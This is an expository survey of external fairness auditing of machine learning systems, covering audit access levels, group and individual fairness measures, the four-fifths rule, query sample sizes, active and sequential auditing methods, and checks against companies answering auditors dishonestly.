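# External auditing of machine learning systems for fairness: open APIs, spot-checks and audits of the design process

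## What an outside auditor can see, and how unfair treatment is measured

Machine learning systems are programs that learn from past examples how to score or sort new cases. Companies and public agencies use them to screen job applicants, price loans, choose which benefit claims to investigate and match faces to photographs. These systems can treat people unfairly even if nobody intended it. They may repeat biases in the decisions they learned from, or make more mistakes about kinds of people who were rare in their examples. A fairness audit examines whether a system treats people unfairly. Most audits compare protected groups, whose members share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Some instead check whether the system treats individuals consistently.

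External auditors do not work for the organisation that builds or runs the system, whereas internal auditors are its own staff. Some external auditors have the organisation's agreement, and in a cooperative audit it gives them privileged access, for example to its code or data. Others have only the access that any customer has, and may not tell the organisation about the audit. Terminology varies, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses "external" only for auditors whom the audited organisation hires, and "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits. Both groups are external in the wider sense used here. The distinction matters when interpreting a result, because a hired auditor usually works under a contract that fixes the scope of the audit, while an uninvited one usually has much less access.

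### From housing testers to sock puppets

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the audit method to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers gathered evidence of racial discrimination that no statute yet prohibited and used it to persuade people. In the 1970s, the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person audits. Testers of different races, matched as closely as possible in everything else, asked about housing, and researchers compared how landlords and agents treated them. The results influenced federal policy.

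Two matched people still differ in ways that nobody can measure, so social scientists began to run correspondence studies, in which they send out fictitious applications and vary one trait. In the best-known example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, and the applicants with white-sounding names got clearly more callbacks. This is a paired test, which compares the outputs for two inputs that differ only in a detail linked to a protected group.

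Such a test covers only a small part of the hiring process. Lincoln Quillian and colleagues analysed more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 went as far as the job offer, and the researchers found substantial further discrimination after the callback. Vecchione and colleagues point out that an audit of a screening program similarly misses any discrimination by a manager who then chooses from the program's list.

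Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, adapted the method to online platforms and described five designs. In a code audit, researchers obtain the program and read it. In a noninvasive user audit, they ask real users what they searched for and what results they got, which gives the researchers no experimental control. A scraping audit sends a platform many automated requests. A sock puppet audit uses programs that pose as users with chosen traits, and a crowdsourced audit replaces those programs with paid people. The sock puppet audit derives directly from the use of testers in housing audits. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, applied it to housing sites, using online profiles built to look like those of people in a particular demographic group.

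### What each kind of access is good for

An open API is a programming interface that lets outsiders send a system inputs of their choice and receive its outputs. It gives black-box access, which means the auditor can see which output follows which input, but not the code, the training data or the weights (the numbers the model learned in training). The auditor can test what the system does with a given case, and whether the output changes when one detail does. Much of this work is spot-checking, which means inspecting a limited sample of inputs and outputs, and what the auditor can prove from a sample depends on the number of queries.

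An audit's findings also depend on the product's settings. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition product, it wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. The ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%. Amazon objected that the test should have used the 99% threshold it recommended for public safety work, and the ACLU replied that real users would probably keep the default too. Vecchione and colleagues, who describe the dispute, favor testing a product as it is actually used rather than under the best conditions. That seems right for a fairness audit, because the recommended threshold doesn't protect anyone if the police leave the default in place.

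Documentation includes design papers, records of internal tests and public summaries. An auditor can learn from these what the developers set out to predict, on whom they tested the system and which faults they already knew about. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give the example of a system trained on judgements from an unrepresentative set of people. An auditor who knows this knows which social biases to test for. They add that a "model card", a short public summary, is much less useful than the full records of training and testing.

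An auditor who has the code and weights can study how a system produces its outputs. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". In 2019 the company's own data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, and a whistleblower made the finding public in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed the company to justify the weighting or drop it. An auditor using a sock puppet account could have noticed angrier posts at the top of the page, but could not have found that emoji reactions counted five times as much as likes.

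An auditor can see from the training data who is in the examples, who is missing and which past decisions the system learned to imitate. If the data also record how each case turned out, the auditor can run the system on them and count its mistakes for each group. But the auditor can't tell from data or code alone how the finished system behaves, because the same data can yield many different models, depending on the learning method and its settings, and these models can differ in accuracy and fairness. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. An auditor who finds a skewed dataset therefore has reason to suspect the system is unfair, but still needs to examine its outputs.

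Decision records are a system's stored outputs for the people it assessed. They are the only direct evidence of what happened to those people, and they reflect the organisation's actual applicants and thresholds. However, an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have worked, so the records can't show which rejections were mistakes. Many organisations also hold no data on race. An auditor can't use old records to test how the system would treat a case that has not arisen.

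A design-process audit examines the documents, code, data and decisions that went into building a system. Queries and decision records show what the system does once it is built.

### Is black-box access enough?

Companies would rather let auditors query a system than read its source code. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They reported that, as of January 2024, the publicly known voluntary external audits of leading proprietary systems had relied on queries and, at most, limited documentation.

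Casper and colleagues argue that querying a system and observing its outputs is not enough for an audit. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they rely on hunches about which ones matter and can miss faults that only unusual inputs trigger. Although one query can reveal a failure, no finite number can prove, without further assumptions, that none exists. Auditors also cannot examine the system's components separately. If a filter removes offensive answers before anyone sees them, auditors cannot tell a fair model from a biased one behind a good filter. On discrimination, Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases and leave the rest unchanged.

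Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor who can also see the model's internal activations can train a second program to guess from them whether the user came across as conservative or liberal. If the guesses are no better than chance, the model holds no usable trace of the user's politics, which is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of conversations that show none. The same logic would apply to race or sex in a hiring model, though Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

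Cen and Alur start from model multiplicity. None of the data, the training procedure or the model design determines how the finished system behaves, so only access to the trained model yields evidence that definitely concerns that system. They treat black-box access, the weakest form, as the minimum every auditor should have. It exposes few trade secrets, allows tests before release and on cases that have not yet come up, and lets auditors reuse the same test after the developer replaces the model. They also argue that human recruiters can misreport their preferences to an auditor, whereas a program answers an auditor's query as it would answer anyone's. The claim about programs is too strong, and their own list of open problems includes how to guarantee that audit evidence reflects the deployed system.

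The two papers agree that the minimum level of access is not necessarily sufficient. Both treat an observed output as sound evidence that something happened but poor evidence of why. Cen and Alur write that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions, on which much of US law depends, or show whether developers followed good practice. They cite Casper and colleagues for the point that outputs give little guidance on how to fix a system. Casper and colleagues, however, never propose auditing without queries.

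Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should routinely have. Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever the stakes call for closer scrutiny. To address the risk of leaks, they propose interfaces that run an auditor's analysis without releasing the model's weights, mock models for developing tests, and secure rooms on the company's premises. Cen and Alur think access to the whole pipeline is often unnecessary, because an audit tailored to one system's internals does not transfer to other systems. They see no clear need for more than query access when a rule concerns outcomes, such as New York City's required comparison of hiring rates, once the auditor knows what the applicants are like.

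That proviso matters because an auditor with only an open API has no real applicants to test, and a hiring rate measured on invented résumés depends as much on who wrote them as on the system. But some of Casper and colleagues' most striking examples, such as harmful abilities that resurface after a little further training, come from large language models and are less relevant to a credit score with twenty inputs. How much access an auditor needs depends on the measure of fairness, since some measures require only outputs and others require facts that no interface returns.

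### Measures that compare groups

If a system flags people for a fraud check and we later learn who committed fraud, each person falls into one of four classes: rightly flagged (true positives, TP), wrongly flagged (false positives, FP), wrongly not flagged (false negatives, FN) or rightly not flagged (true negatives, TN). N is the number of people in a group. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who committed fraud.

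Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 20% and 40%. In the first group, the system flags 140 people correctly and 60 incorrectly. In the second, it flags 280 correctly and 120 incorrectly.

| Measure | Formula | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | (TP + FN) / N | 20% | 40% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / N | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 7.5% | 20% |
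| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | 30% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 70% | 70% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP), or 1 − PPV | 30% | 30% |
| False positive share | FP / N | 6% | 12% |

The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive a given outcome, here a flag. An auditor can compute it from outputs and group membership alone. Statistical parity requires this rate to be equal across groups, or to differ by no more than some tolerance. The measures in the lower rows, starting with the false positive rate, also require knowing each person's true status.

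These measures also matter to different people. An investigator opening a file wants to know how likely the flag is to be wrong, which is the false discovery rate, 30% for both groups. An honest claimant wants to know the risk of being wrongly flagged, which is the false positive rate, 7.5% in the first group (60 of 800 honest people) and 20% in the second (120 of 600). The false positive share divides the number of wrongly flagged people by everybody in the group, including the guilty, so it gives smaller figures for the same events. An agency could truthfully report equal treatment by publishing only the false discovery rate, even if a newspaper that computed only the false positive rate had truthfully reported that honest people in the second group faced nearly three times the risk.

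### Why the measures cannot all agree

The conflict in the example is a matter of arithmetic, and better engineering of the same kind would not remove it. Begin with the people whom the system flags rightly. There are p × N people for whom the prediction is true, and the system finds all but a fraction FNR of them, so

TP = p × N × (1 − FNR).

The positive predictive value fixes how many wrong flags come with each right one. From PPV = TP / (TP + FP) it follows that

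FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

The false positive rate divides those wrong flags by the number of people who should not have received one, which is (1 − p) × N. Substituting both expressions, N cancels and leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the group's base rate, PPV is the share of its flagged members who are true cases, FNR is the share of its true cases that the system misses, and FPR is the share of its other members whom the system flags. The right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.075 for the first group and 0.667 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.2 for the second, as in the table. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2016, in a study of tools that predict reoffending.

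If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, everything on the right of the equation is equal except p/(1 − p), which grows with the base rate. So when base rates differ, the positive predictive value, the false positive rate and the false negative rate cannot all be equal across the groups, as long as the system makes both right and wrong flags. The result is usually stated for "imperfect" prediction, which is slightly loose. A system that misses some true cases but never flags anyone wrongly is imperfect, yet it can have a PPV of 100%, an FPR of zero and the same FNR in every group. The result also holds with the false discovery rate in place of PPV, since the false discovery rate is 1 − PPV.

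Any two of the three rates can still be equal across the groups, but the third will then differ. Suppose the agency sets the false positive rate at 7.5% in both groups and keeps the false discovery rate at 30%. In the second group, it can then flag only 45 people wrongly, which limits it to 105 correct flags. It misses 295 of the 400 true cases, or about 74%, compared with 30% in the first group.

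Statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates, adds another constraint. A group's selection rate multiplied by its PPV equals p × (1 − FNR), where p is the base rate, because both products give the share of the group that is correctly flagged. If two groups have equal selection rates and equal PPV but different base rates, their false negative rates must differ, unless the system finds no true cases. An auditor who reports a failure on one of these measures has to explain why that measure, rather than another, should govern the case. The choice doesn't follow from the formulas, but they show how requiring equality on one measure affects the others.

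### The four-fifths rule and the role of chance

American employment auditors mostly work with selection rates, the share of each group that receives a benefit such as an interview. They divide each group's rate by that of the most selected group to get the impact ratio. In 1978 four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, under which a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, would generally count as evidence of adverse impact. An employer had to show that a test was valid for the job, a technical and costly task, only if the test had an adverse impact.

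A ratio takes no account of sample size. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the impact ratio is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76, below the line. To see whether luck could explain the gap, a statistician can use the pooled z-test, which divides the difference between the two rates by the amount that such differences typically vary by chance:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ].

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and s is the selection rate in both groups together, 0.44. This gives z = 0.12/0.070, or about 1.7. A difference is usually called statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance about one time in twenty when there is no real difference. So this gap breaks the four-fifths rule but could well be due to chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same two rates, the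 ratio is still 0.76, but z is about 5.4, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. A stricter definition of adverse impact combines the two tests and requires a disparity that is both large (a ratio below 0.8) and statistically significant.

Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, object mainly to the belief that a ratio above 0.8 makes a system lawful. The rule is not a legal test of discrimination. The agencies that wrote it called it a rule of thumb for setting their own enforcement priorities, and the Supreme Court observed in 1988 that it had been no more than a rule of thumb for the courts either. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. Even when the statistical disparity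 is convincing, the employer may show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, and the plaintiff may answer that a less discriminatory alternative would have served as well.

They also think the ratio is a crude statistic, and their examples support this. If a firm hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but with one more woman and one fewer man hired, the rule would have indicated discrimination against men. The ratio is also distorted by how selective the employer is. An employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold, though the rates differ by only half a percentage point. One that hires 90% and 73% passes at 0.81, despite a difference of 17 points. A z-test gives the opposite results. The second employer's gap is statistically significant with only 100 applicants in each group (z of about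 3.1), while the first employer's is not significant even with 1,000 in each (z of about 0.9).

A significance test can miss real discrimination when the dataset is small, and with enough data almost any trivial difference becomes significant. Cen and Alur point out that a company gains by handing over as little data as it can if the auditor presumes the system fair until proven otherwise, whereas a presumption of unfairness gives it an incentive to supply more. Under either presumption, failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that there is none, so a clean result on a small sample is weak evidence of fairness.

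Many systems rank applicants by score and let the employer choose the cutoff. If two groups' scores are distributed differently, the impact ratio changes with the cutoff. An employer can choose a cutoff at which the groups' selection rates look equal even though one group is ranked consistently lower, which matters if a recruiter then works down the list. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who test a model, remove the inputs that contribute to a disparity, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. They worry that developers who work this way will aim for a passing ratio without asking why the disparity arose or whether the selections are accurate, which selection rates don't measure. Outside auditors have also used the ratio as a benchmark, including those who examined the hiring-test company pymetrics.

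The four-fifths rule is losing what official standing it had. NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* describes a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 that found the Guidelines' treatment of disparate impact inconsistent with Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The federal personnel office dropped its references to the Guidelines from 31 July. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to take final action on rescinding its own version in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. An unsigned news item, TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, reports that the vote was two to one on 8 December and that liability for disparate impact under Title VII remains. Anyone can still compute the ratio, and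 New York City's rules require auditors to do so.

### Fairness to individuals

All these measures are averages, and an average can hide arbitrary treatment. An employer that chose men on merit and an equal share of women by lottery would have an impact ratio of exactly 1. Individual fairness is the requirement that people who are alike in relevant respects be treated alike. Cen and Alur give the standard formula:

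D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × d(x, x′) for every pair of people x and x′.

The function d measures how far apart two people are in the respects that matter for the decision, D measures how far apart the system's outputs for them are, and L is a constant that limits how quickly the outputs may diverge as the people become more different. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing d. Two applicants with the same skills, one of whom took three years out to raise a child, are identical under one choice of d and far apart under another, and an auditor cannot determine from data which choice is right. The condition also covers every possible pair of people, so an auditor can refute it by finding one pair that violates it but cannot fully confirm it by checking a sample.

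Auditors can test for it in three ways. The simplest is to submit the same input twice. The distance between a person and themselves is zero, so the two outputs must be the same. If the system involves chance, however, its answers can differ without violating the formula, because Cen and Alur define the output as a set of probabilities. A program that gives an applicant the same 60% chance on Monday and Tuesday satisfies the formula even if it answers yes the first time and no the second. An auditor who counts that as unfair is applying a stricter standard than the formula, one that most rejected applicants would probably want too.

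Comparing similar people takes more judgement, because the auditor must choose a version of the distance measure d, then find or construct pairs of people who are close under it and look for outputs that are far apart. A paired test is a special case where the two inputs differ only in a detail that is linked to a protected group and that the auditor believes should not matter.

An auditor can also follow one person across many decisions. The formula doesn't cover this, because it applies to many people judged by one system. Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers judge independently, about one applicant in a thousand is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same screening program and cutoff, half of the applicants are rejected by all ten. Each employer's selection rates, error rates and impact ratios can be identical in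 both situations. An auditor can detect systemic rejection, the rejection of one person everywhere they apply, only by linking that person's results across employers.

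## How many queries an audit needs, and what they can prove

### Spot-checks

Suppose an auditor draws 100 cases at random from those a system handles, checks the output for each and finds nothing wrong. If the system mishandles a share q of all cases, each random case misses the fault with probability 1 − q, and n independent cases all miss it with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a fault affects 1% of cases, an audit of 100 cases has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing it. In a system that decides a million cases a year, the same fault would cause 10,000 wrong decisions annually.

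If 100 checks find no fault, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the fault affects less than about 3% of cases. This figure comes from solving (1 − q)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, where q is the fault rate at which 100 clean checks would happen only 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, n clean checks rule out rates above 3/n, so it takes about 300 clean checks to rule out rates above 1% and about 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1%.

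When an audit finds faults, a small sample reveals little about how common they are. Two faults in 100 random checks are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

All this assumes the auditor can recognise a fault. Doing so is easy when each input has a known right answer, as in tests of face analysis on labelled photographs. A rejected loan application rarely looks unfair on its own, so the auditor has to compare rejection rates between groups, which takes many more queries.

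### Comparing two groups

Suppose the auditor submits n cases from each of two groups whose true selection rates are p₁ and p₂. The estimated gap between the rates varies from sample to sample, and its typical error (the standard error) is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ].

About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap. When both rates are near 50%, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25, so the margin of error E is 1.96 × √(0.5/n). Solving for n gives

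n = 1.96² × 0.5 / E² ≈ 1.92/E².

For a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 769 queries per group, or 1,538 in all. A margin of 2 points takes about 4,800 per group. Halving the margin quadruples the number of queries, because E is squared.

If the true gap is 5 points, an audit with 769 cases per group will find a statistically significant difference only about half the time, because the estimate is about as likely to fall below 5 points as above it. An 80% chance of a significant result requires about 1,570 cases per group. Auditing the impact ratio requires even more cases when selection rates are low. If an employer selects 10% of men and 8% of women, the ratio is 0.8 but the gap is only 2 points, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 3,200 cases per group.

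These numbers assume that the auditor can sample equal numbers from both groups. If one group makes up 4% of the population and the auditor draws at random from everybody, collecting 769 of its members takes about 19,000 draws. Those draws would also include more than 18,000 members of the other group, so the auditor would know that group's selection rate almost exactly. About 400 members of the small group would then be enough for a 5-point margin, but finding them still takes about 10,000 draws.

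### Choosing the inputs

An auditor with an open API can avoid these extra queries by choosing 769 cases from each group, whatever the groups' sizes. Choosing cases by group reduces the number needed for spot-checks just as much. If the 1% fault above falls entirely on the group that makes up 4% of the population, it affects a quarter of that group. A hundred random cases include about four of the group's members and still miss the fault 37% of the time. Eleven cases drawn from the group alone find it about 96% of the time.

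This freedom does not reduce accuracy if the auditor has a pool of real cases, knows each person's group and draws at random within each group. Such pools are hard to get. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) point out that realistic inputs such as patient records and job applications are sensitive and fall under data-protection law, and that public datasets may not resemble the people a system serves. Auditors therefore often write their own inputs, which can mislead them about real selection rates.

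Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than $40,000 and rejects everyone else. An auditor who submits made-up applications with the same incomes for both groups will find no gap in approval rates. But if 60% of one group's real applicants earn more than $40,000 and 40% of the other's do, the gap in real approval rates is 20 points. Both results are correct, but the auditor's shows only that the lender treats applicants with equal incomes the same. To measure the gap in real approval rates, the auditor would need data on real applicants.

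### Letting earlier answers pick the next query

Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves every applicant whose credit score reaches some cutoff between 300 and 850, but doesn't know the cutoff. The auditor asks about a score of 575. If the lender approves it, the cutoff is 575 or lower, and the next query is about a score halfway down the remaining range. Each answer halves the range, so ten queries find the exact cutoff. If the auditor also knows how scores are distributed in each group, they can calculate the approval rates with no sampling error.

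This is active auditing, in which the auditor chooses each query based on the earlier answers. Yan and Zhang (2022) formulated the problem in general terms in *Active Fairness Auditing*. They were concerned that even in Norway regulators could engage with only a small fraction of the companies using these systems. Their auditor knows the distribution of cases and the family of models the company's model belongs to, for example all linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cutoff. The auditor doesn't know which member of the family the company uses, and wants to estimate its statistical parity gap to within ε. Random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² queries whatever the model, as derived above.

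Yan and Zhang's auditor keeps track of V, the set of all models in the family that agree with every answer so far, and computes the largest and smallest gap that any of them has. Once those two gaps differ by no more than 2ε, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint, which must lie within ε of the truth. Until then, the auditor chooses the query that leaves the least work in the worst case, where the remaining work is

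Cost(V) = 0 if the gaps in V differ by at most 2ε, and otherwise 1 + minₓ max_y Cost(V[x, y]).

Here x is a possible query, y is a possible answer to it, and V[x, y] is the set of models in V that answer x with y. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method has a better worst case. They also prove that even approximating Cost(V) is computationally intractable under a standard assumption. They therefore offer a randomised algorithm that may use more queries but runs efficiently, given suitable learning and optimisation routines.

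The result of such an audit is stronger than an ordinary estimate because it holds for every model in the family that fits the answers, so it remains valid if the company later switches to another such model. Random sampling doesn't guarantee this. In one example, the auditor has seen half of a group's possible cases, and two models that agree on all of those cases still have gaps that differ by as much as 50 points. But the guarantee can require many more queries. In another example, a few random queries estimate the gap to within 25 points however large the population is, while the guarantee requires a number of queries proportional to the population.

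Whether active auditing saves queries depends on the family of models. For linear classifiers with d inputs, and groups whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions, Yan and Zhang show that the number of queries grows roughly as the smaller of d and 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error. With 20 inputs and an allowed error of one percentage point, d is 20 and 1/ε² is 10,000 (ignoring constants and logarithms), so the auditor may as well learn the whole model. But for very flexible families, they prove that there are populations and models for which no method does much better than random sampling. Large language models are extremely flexible, so the theory gives no guarantee of savings for them.

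### Bounded Active Fairness Auditing

In *Audit Me If You Can* (January 2026), Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues tried the approach on language models anyway. Their method, Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA), audits systems that return scores. It measures how well the scores rank cases within each group using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case (say, a hateful comment) scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The disparity is the difference between the two groups' AUCs.

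1. The auditor assembles a pool of about 50,000 texts, each with a known group and a known correct label, and queries the system on a few of them that cover every combination of group and label.
2. The auditor trains two surrogate models, both based on BERT, a small open language model. Each must reproduce the scores received so far to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that constraint, the auditor trains one surrogate to make the disparity as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible.
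3. The two surrogates' disparities serve as upper and lower bounds on the real one, and their midpoint is the current estimate.
4. For every text not yet queried, the auditor computes how far apart the two surrogates' scores are. The 16 texts with the widest differences go to the system next, after a correction that keeps the mix of groups and labels close to that of the pool.
5. The auditor retrains both surrogates on the enlarged set of answers, and stops when half the distance between the bounds falls below the chosen tolerance or the budget runs out.

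The fourth step matters most. If the surrogates disagree on a query, any answer will contradict at least one of them (unless their scores are nearly equal), and the bounds should move closer together. The auditor would probably learn little from a query on which they agree.

Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws at random in fixed proportions from each group. In the first case study, they audited a hate speech classifier whose training labels they had partly corrupted to create a disparity of about 0.14. BAFA needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while stratified sampling needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. For an error of 0.05, BAFA needed 80 and stratified sampling 452. In the second case study, GPT-4.1-mini estimated how likely each of several short biographies was to describe a professor, and the disparity between men and women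 was between 0.02 and 0.045. BAFA needed 340 queries for an error of 0.02 and 148 for 0.05, while stratified sampling needed 1,748 and 212.

The second study is closer to a real audit, because nobody had planted the disparity and the surrogate was a very different kind of model from the system under test. A fivefold saving therefore seems a better guide than 41-fold. Meeting the looser threshold of 0.05 means little in that study, because an auditor who reported zero disparity without sending any queries would also have met it. For the first 100 queries or so, BAFA was less accurate than stratified sampling.

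An auditor may also have an accurate estimate without knowing that it is accurate. The researchers counted queries until the average error over 20 runs fell below the threshold, which they could do only because they knew the true disparity. A real auditor doesn't know it and must rely on the bounds. In the hate speech study, the bounds contained the true disparity more than 95% of the time. With the biographies, they contained it only 33% to 37% of the time, depending on the version of the method, though they usually missed by only a little (about 0.01 on average). Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between BERT and the much larger model, and advise treating the bounds as a working indication of uncertainty, not a guarantee. An auditor who had to defend a finding in court would probably do better to confirm it with a random sample.

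BAFA uses fewer queries but more computation. Each query took 17 to 40 seconds of total running time on a high-end graphics processor, and a full run on the biographies took about six to eight hours. If the provider charges a fraction of a cent per query, it may be cheaper to buy the extra 1,400 queries. The method makes more sense when the provider limits the number of queries, or when an auditor wants to repeat the audit after every update. It also requires a correct label for every text in the pool, which auditors of hiring or lending systems often lack.

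### Stopping early

An auditor who only needs to know whether a gap exceeds some permitted level may not need a precise estimate. A large violation should show up after relatively few queries. But the auditor can't run an ordinary significance test after every query and stop at the first significant result, because each test is another chance of a false alarm, and together they push the error rate far above the nominal 5%.

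Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed a test for this situation. The auditor sets a tolerance, 5 points in their experiments, and queries random cases from a pool one at a time. After each answer the auditor computes

Λ = log ( best likelihood with a gap above 5 points / best likelihood with a gap of 5 points or less ).

The likelihood is the probability of the observed answers under a given pair of selection rates, and the "best" pair is the one that makes it highest. If Λ reaches 2.77, the answers are 16 times as likely under the best violating pair as under the best compliant pair, and the auditor declares a violation. If Λ falls to −1.56, the auditor declares compliance. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the pool runs out, the audit is inconclusive. The thresholds come from Abraham Wald's sequential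 test, which was designed for a simpler problem, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues claim no exact error rates for them here.

They tested models that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and compared men with women. They measured both statistical parity and equal opportunity, which compares selection rates only among people who actually earn that much. The table gives their results for the better trained of two ordinary models on each dataset, averaged over 20 runs. The last column is for an auditor who uses the whole budget before deciding.

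| Dataset and measure | True gap | Mean queries | Correct verdict | Inconclusive | Correct with full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, statistical parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| California, statistical parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| California, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% | 95% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% | 100% |

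The number of queries needed depends mainly on how far the gap lies from the tolerance. The gap exceeds the tolerance by about 12 points in the first row and about 4 in the second. At a third of the distance, the test should need roughly nine times as many queries, and it actually needed about twelve times as many. When the gap is close to the tolerance, the test mostly fails to decide, but it never gave a wrong verdict for the models in the table. The perfect score in the bottom right corner is less impressive than it looks, because the full budget there covered all 3,362 cases in the pool, the same cases used to calculate the true gap.

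Pitsiorlas and colleagues also tested how much it helps an auditor to see more than the model's yes-or-no decisions. In the second row, an auditor who saw the model's probability scores needed 2,157 queries on average, and one who saw the logits (the raw numbers before their conversion to probabilities) needed 708. But these auditors were comparing average scores or logits, and two groups can have the same average score and different selection rates. Logits also didn't help in the third row, where the auditor who saw them usually reached no verdict, although an auditor who saw only decisions reached one in most runs.

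The sequential test requires less than BAFA, since it needs no surrogate and, for statistical parity, no correct labels. But it shows only whether the disparity exceeds a single tolerance, while BAFA estimates the disparity itself.

### Many groups at once

Real populations have more than two groups, and ten groups make 45 pairs to compare. The largest of 45 noisy gap estimates will tend to overstate the true gap. To have all 45 estimates within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, an auditor can use the conservative Bonferroni correction, which replaces 1.96 in the sample-size formula with about 3.26. That raises the number of queries from 769 to about 2,100 per group, or 21,000 in total.

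Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose a way to reduce this. Their auditor looks for the largest gap between any two groups, and learns what they call bias probes, simple functions that compare the system's behaviour across people from different groups. The auditor queries the system where the remaining candidate probes disagree. Ajarra and Basu prove that, when the answers are honest, a number of queries on the order of

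(D + log(4/δ)) / ε

is enough, where ε is the permitted error, δ is the chance that the audit fails, and D measures how complicated the comparisons between groups can be. Because ε is not squared, going from an error of 5 points to 1 point multiplies this bound by about five, where random sampling would need 25 times as many queries.

As with Yan and Zhang, the auditor has to assume a family of models, and if that family is flexible, D may be so large that the saving disappears. Pitsiorlas and colleagues assume nothing about the model's form, but they handle only two groups. The probes also show in which parts of the population the disparity is large. They need not reveal the model itself, which may matter to companies that resist audits for fear that someone will copy their system. In Ajarra and Basu's experiments, auditors could estimate the disparity accurately while several different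 models still fitted all the answers.

### Tying the answers to the system in use

Most of these calculations assume that the answers come from the same system that real people face, but a company could answer an auditor differently from its customers. Researchers have proposed several ways to check for this, all of which need something beyond the API.

The most direct way to check an API's answers is to compare them with a second source of outputs. In *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) combine an official API with data that the auditor collects from the public website as an ordinary user. In their simulation, a video platform pays some of its 1,000 creators at a higher rate per view. The API reports each creator's popularity and earnings, and the auditor can work out the same figures from the views and payment rates on the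 website. The API gives false earnings for about one creator in fifteen. The auditor has around 200 queries, uses a little under half of them only to estimate how fairly the platform pays, and uses the rest to compare the two sources. The estimate then has an error of 10%, and the auditor has a 96% chance of finding at least one inconsistency. By the same arithmetic as for spot-checks, about 47 independent comparisons would also give a 96% chance.

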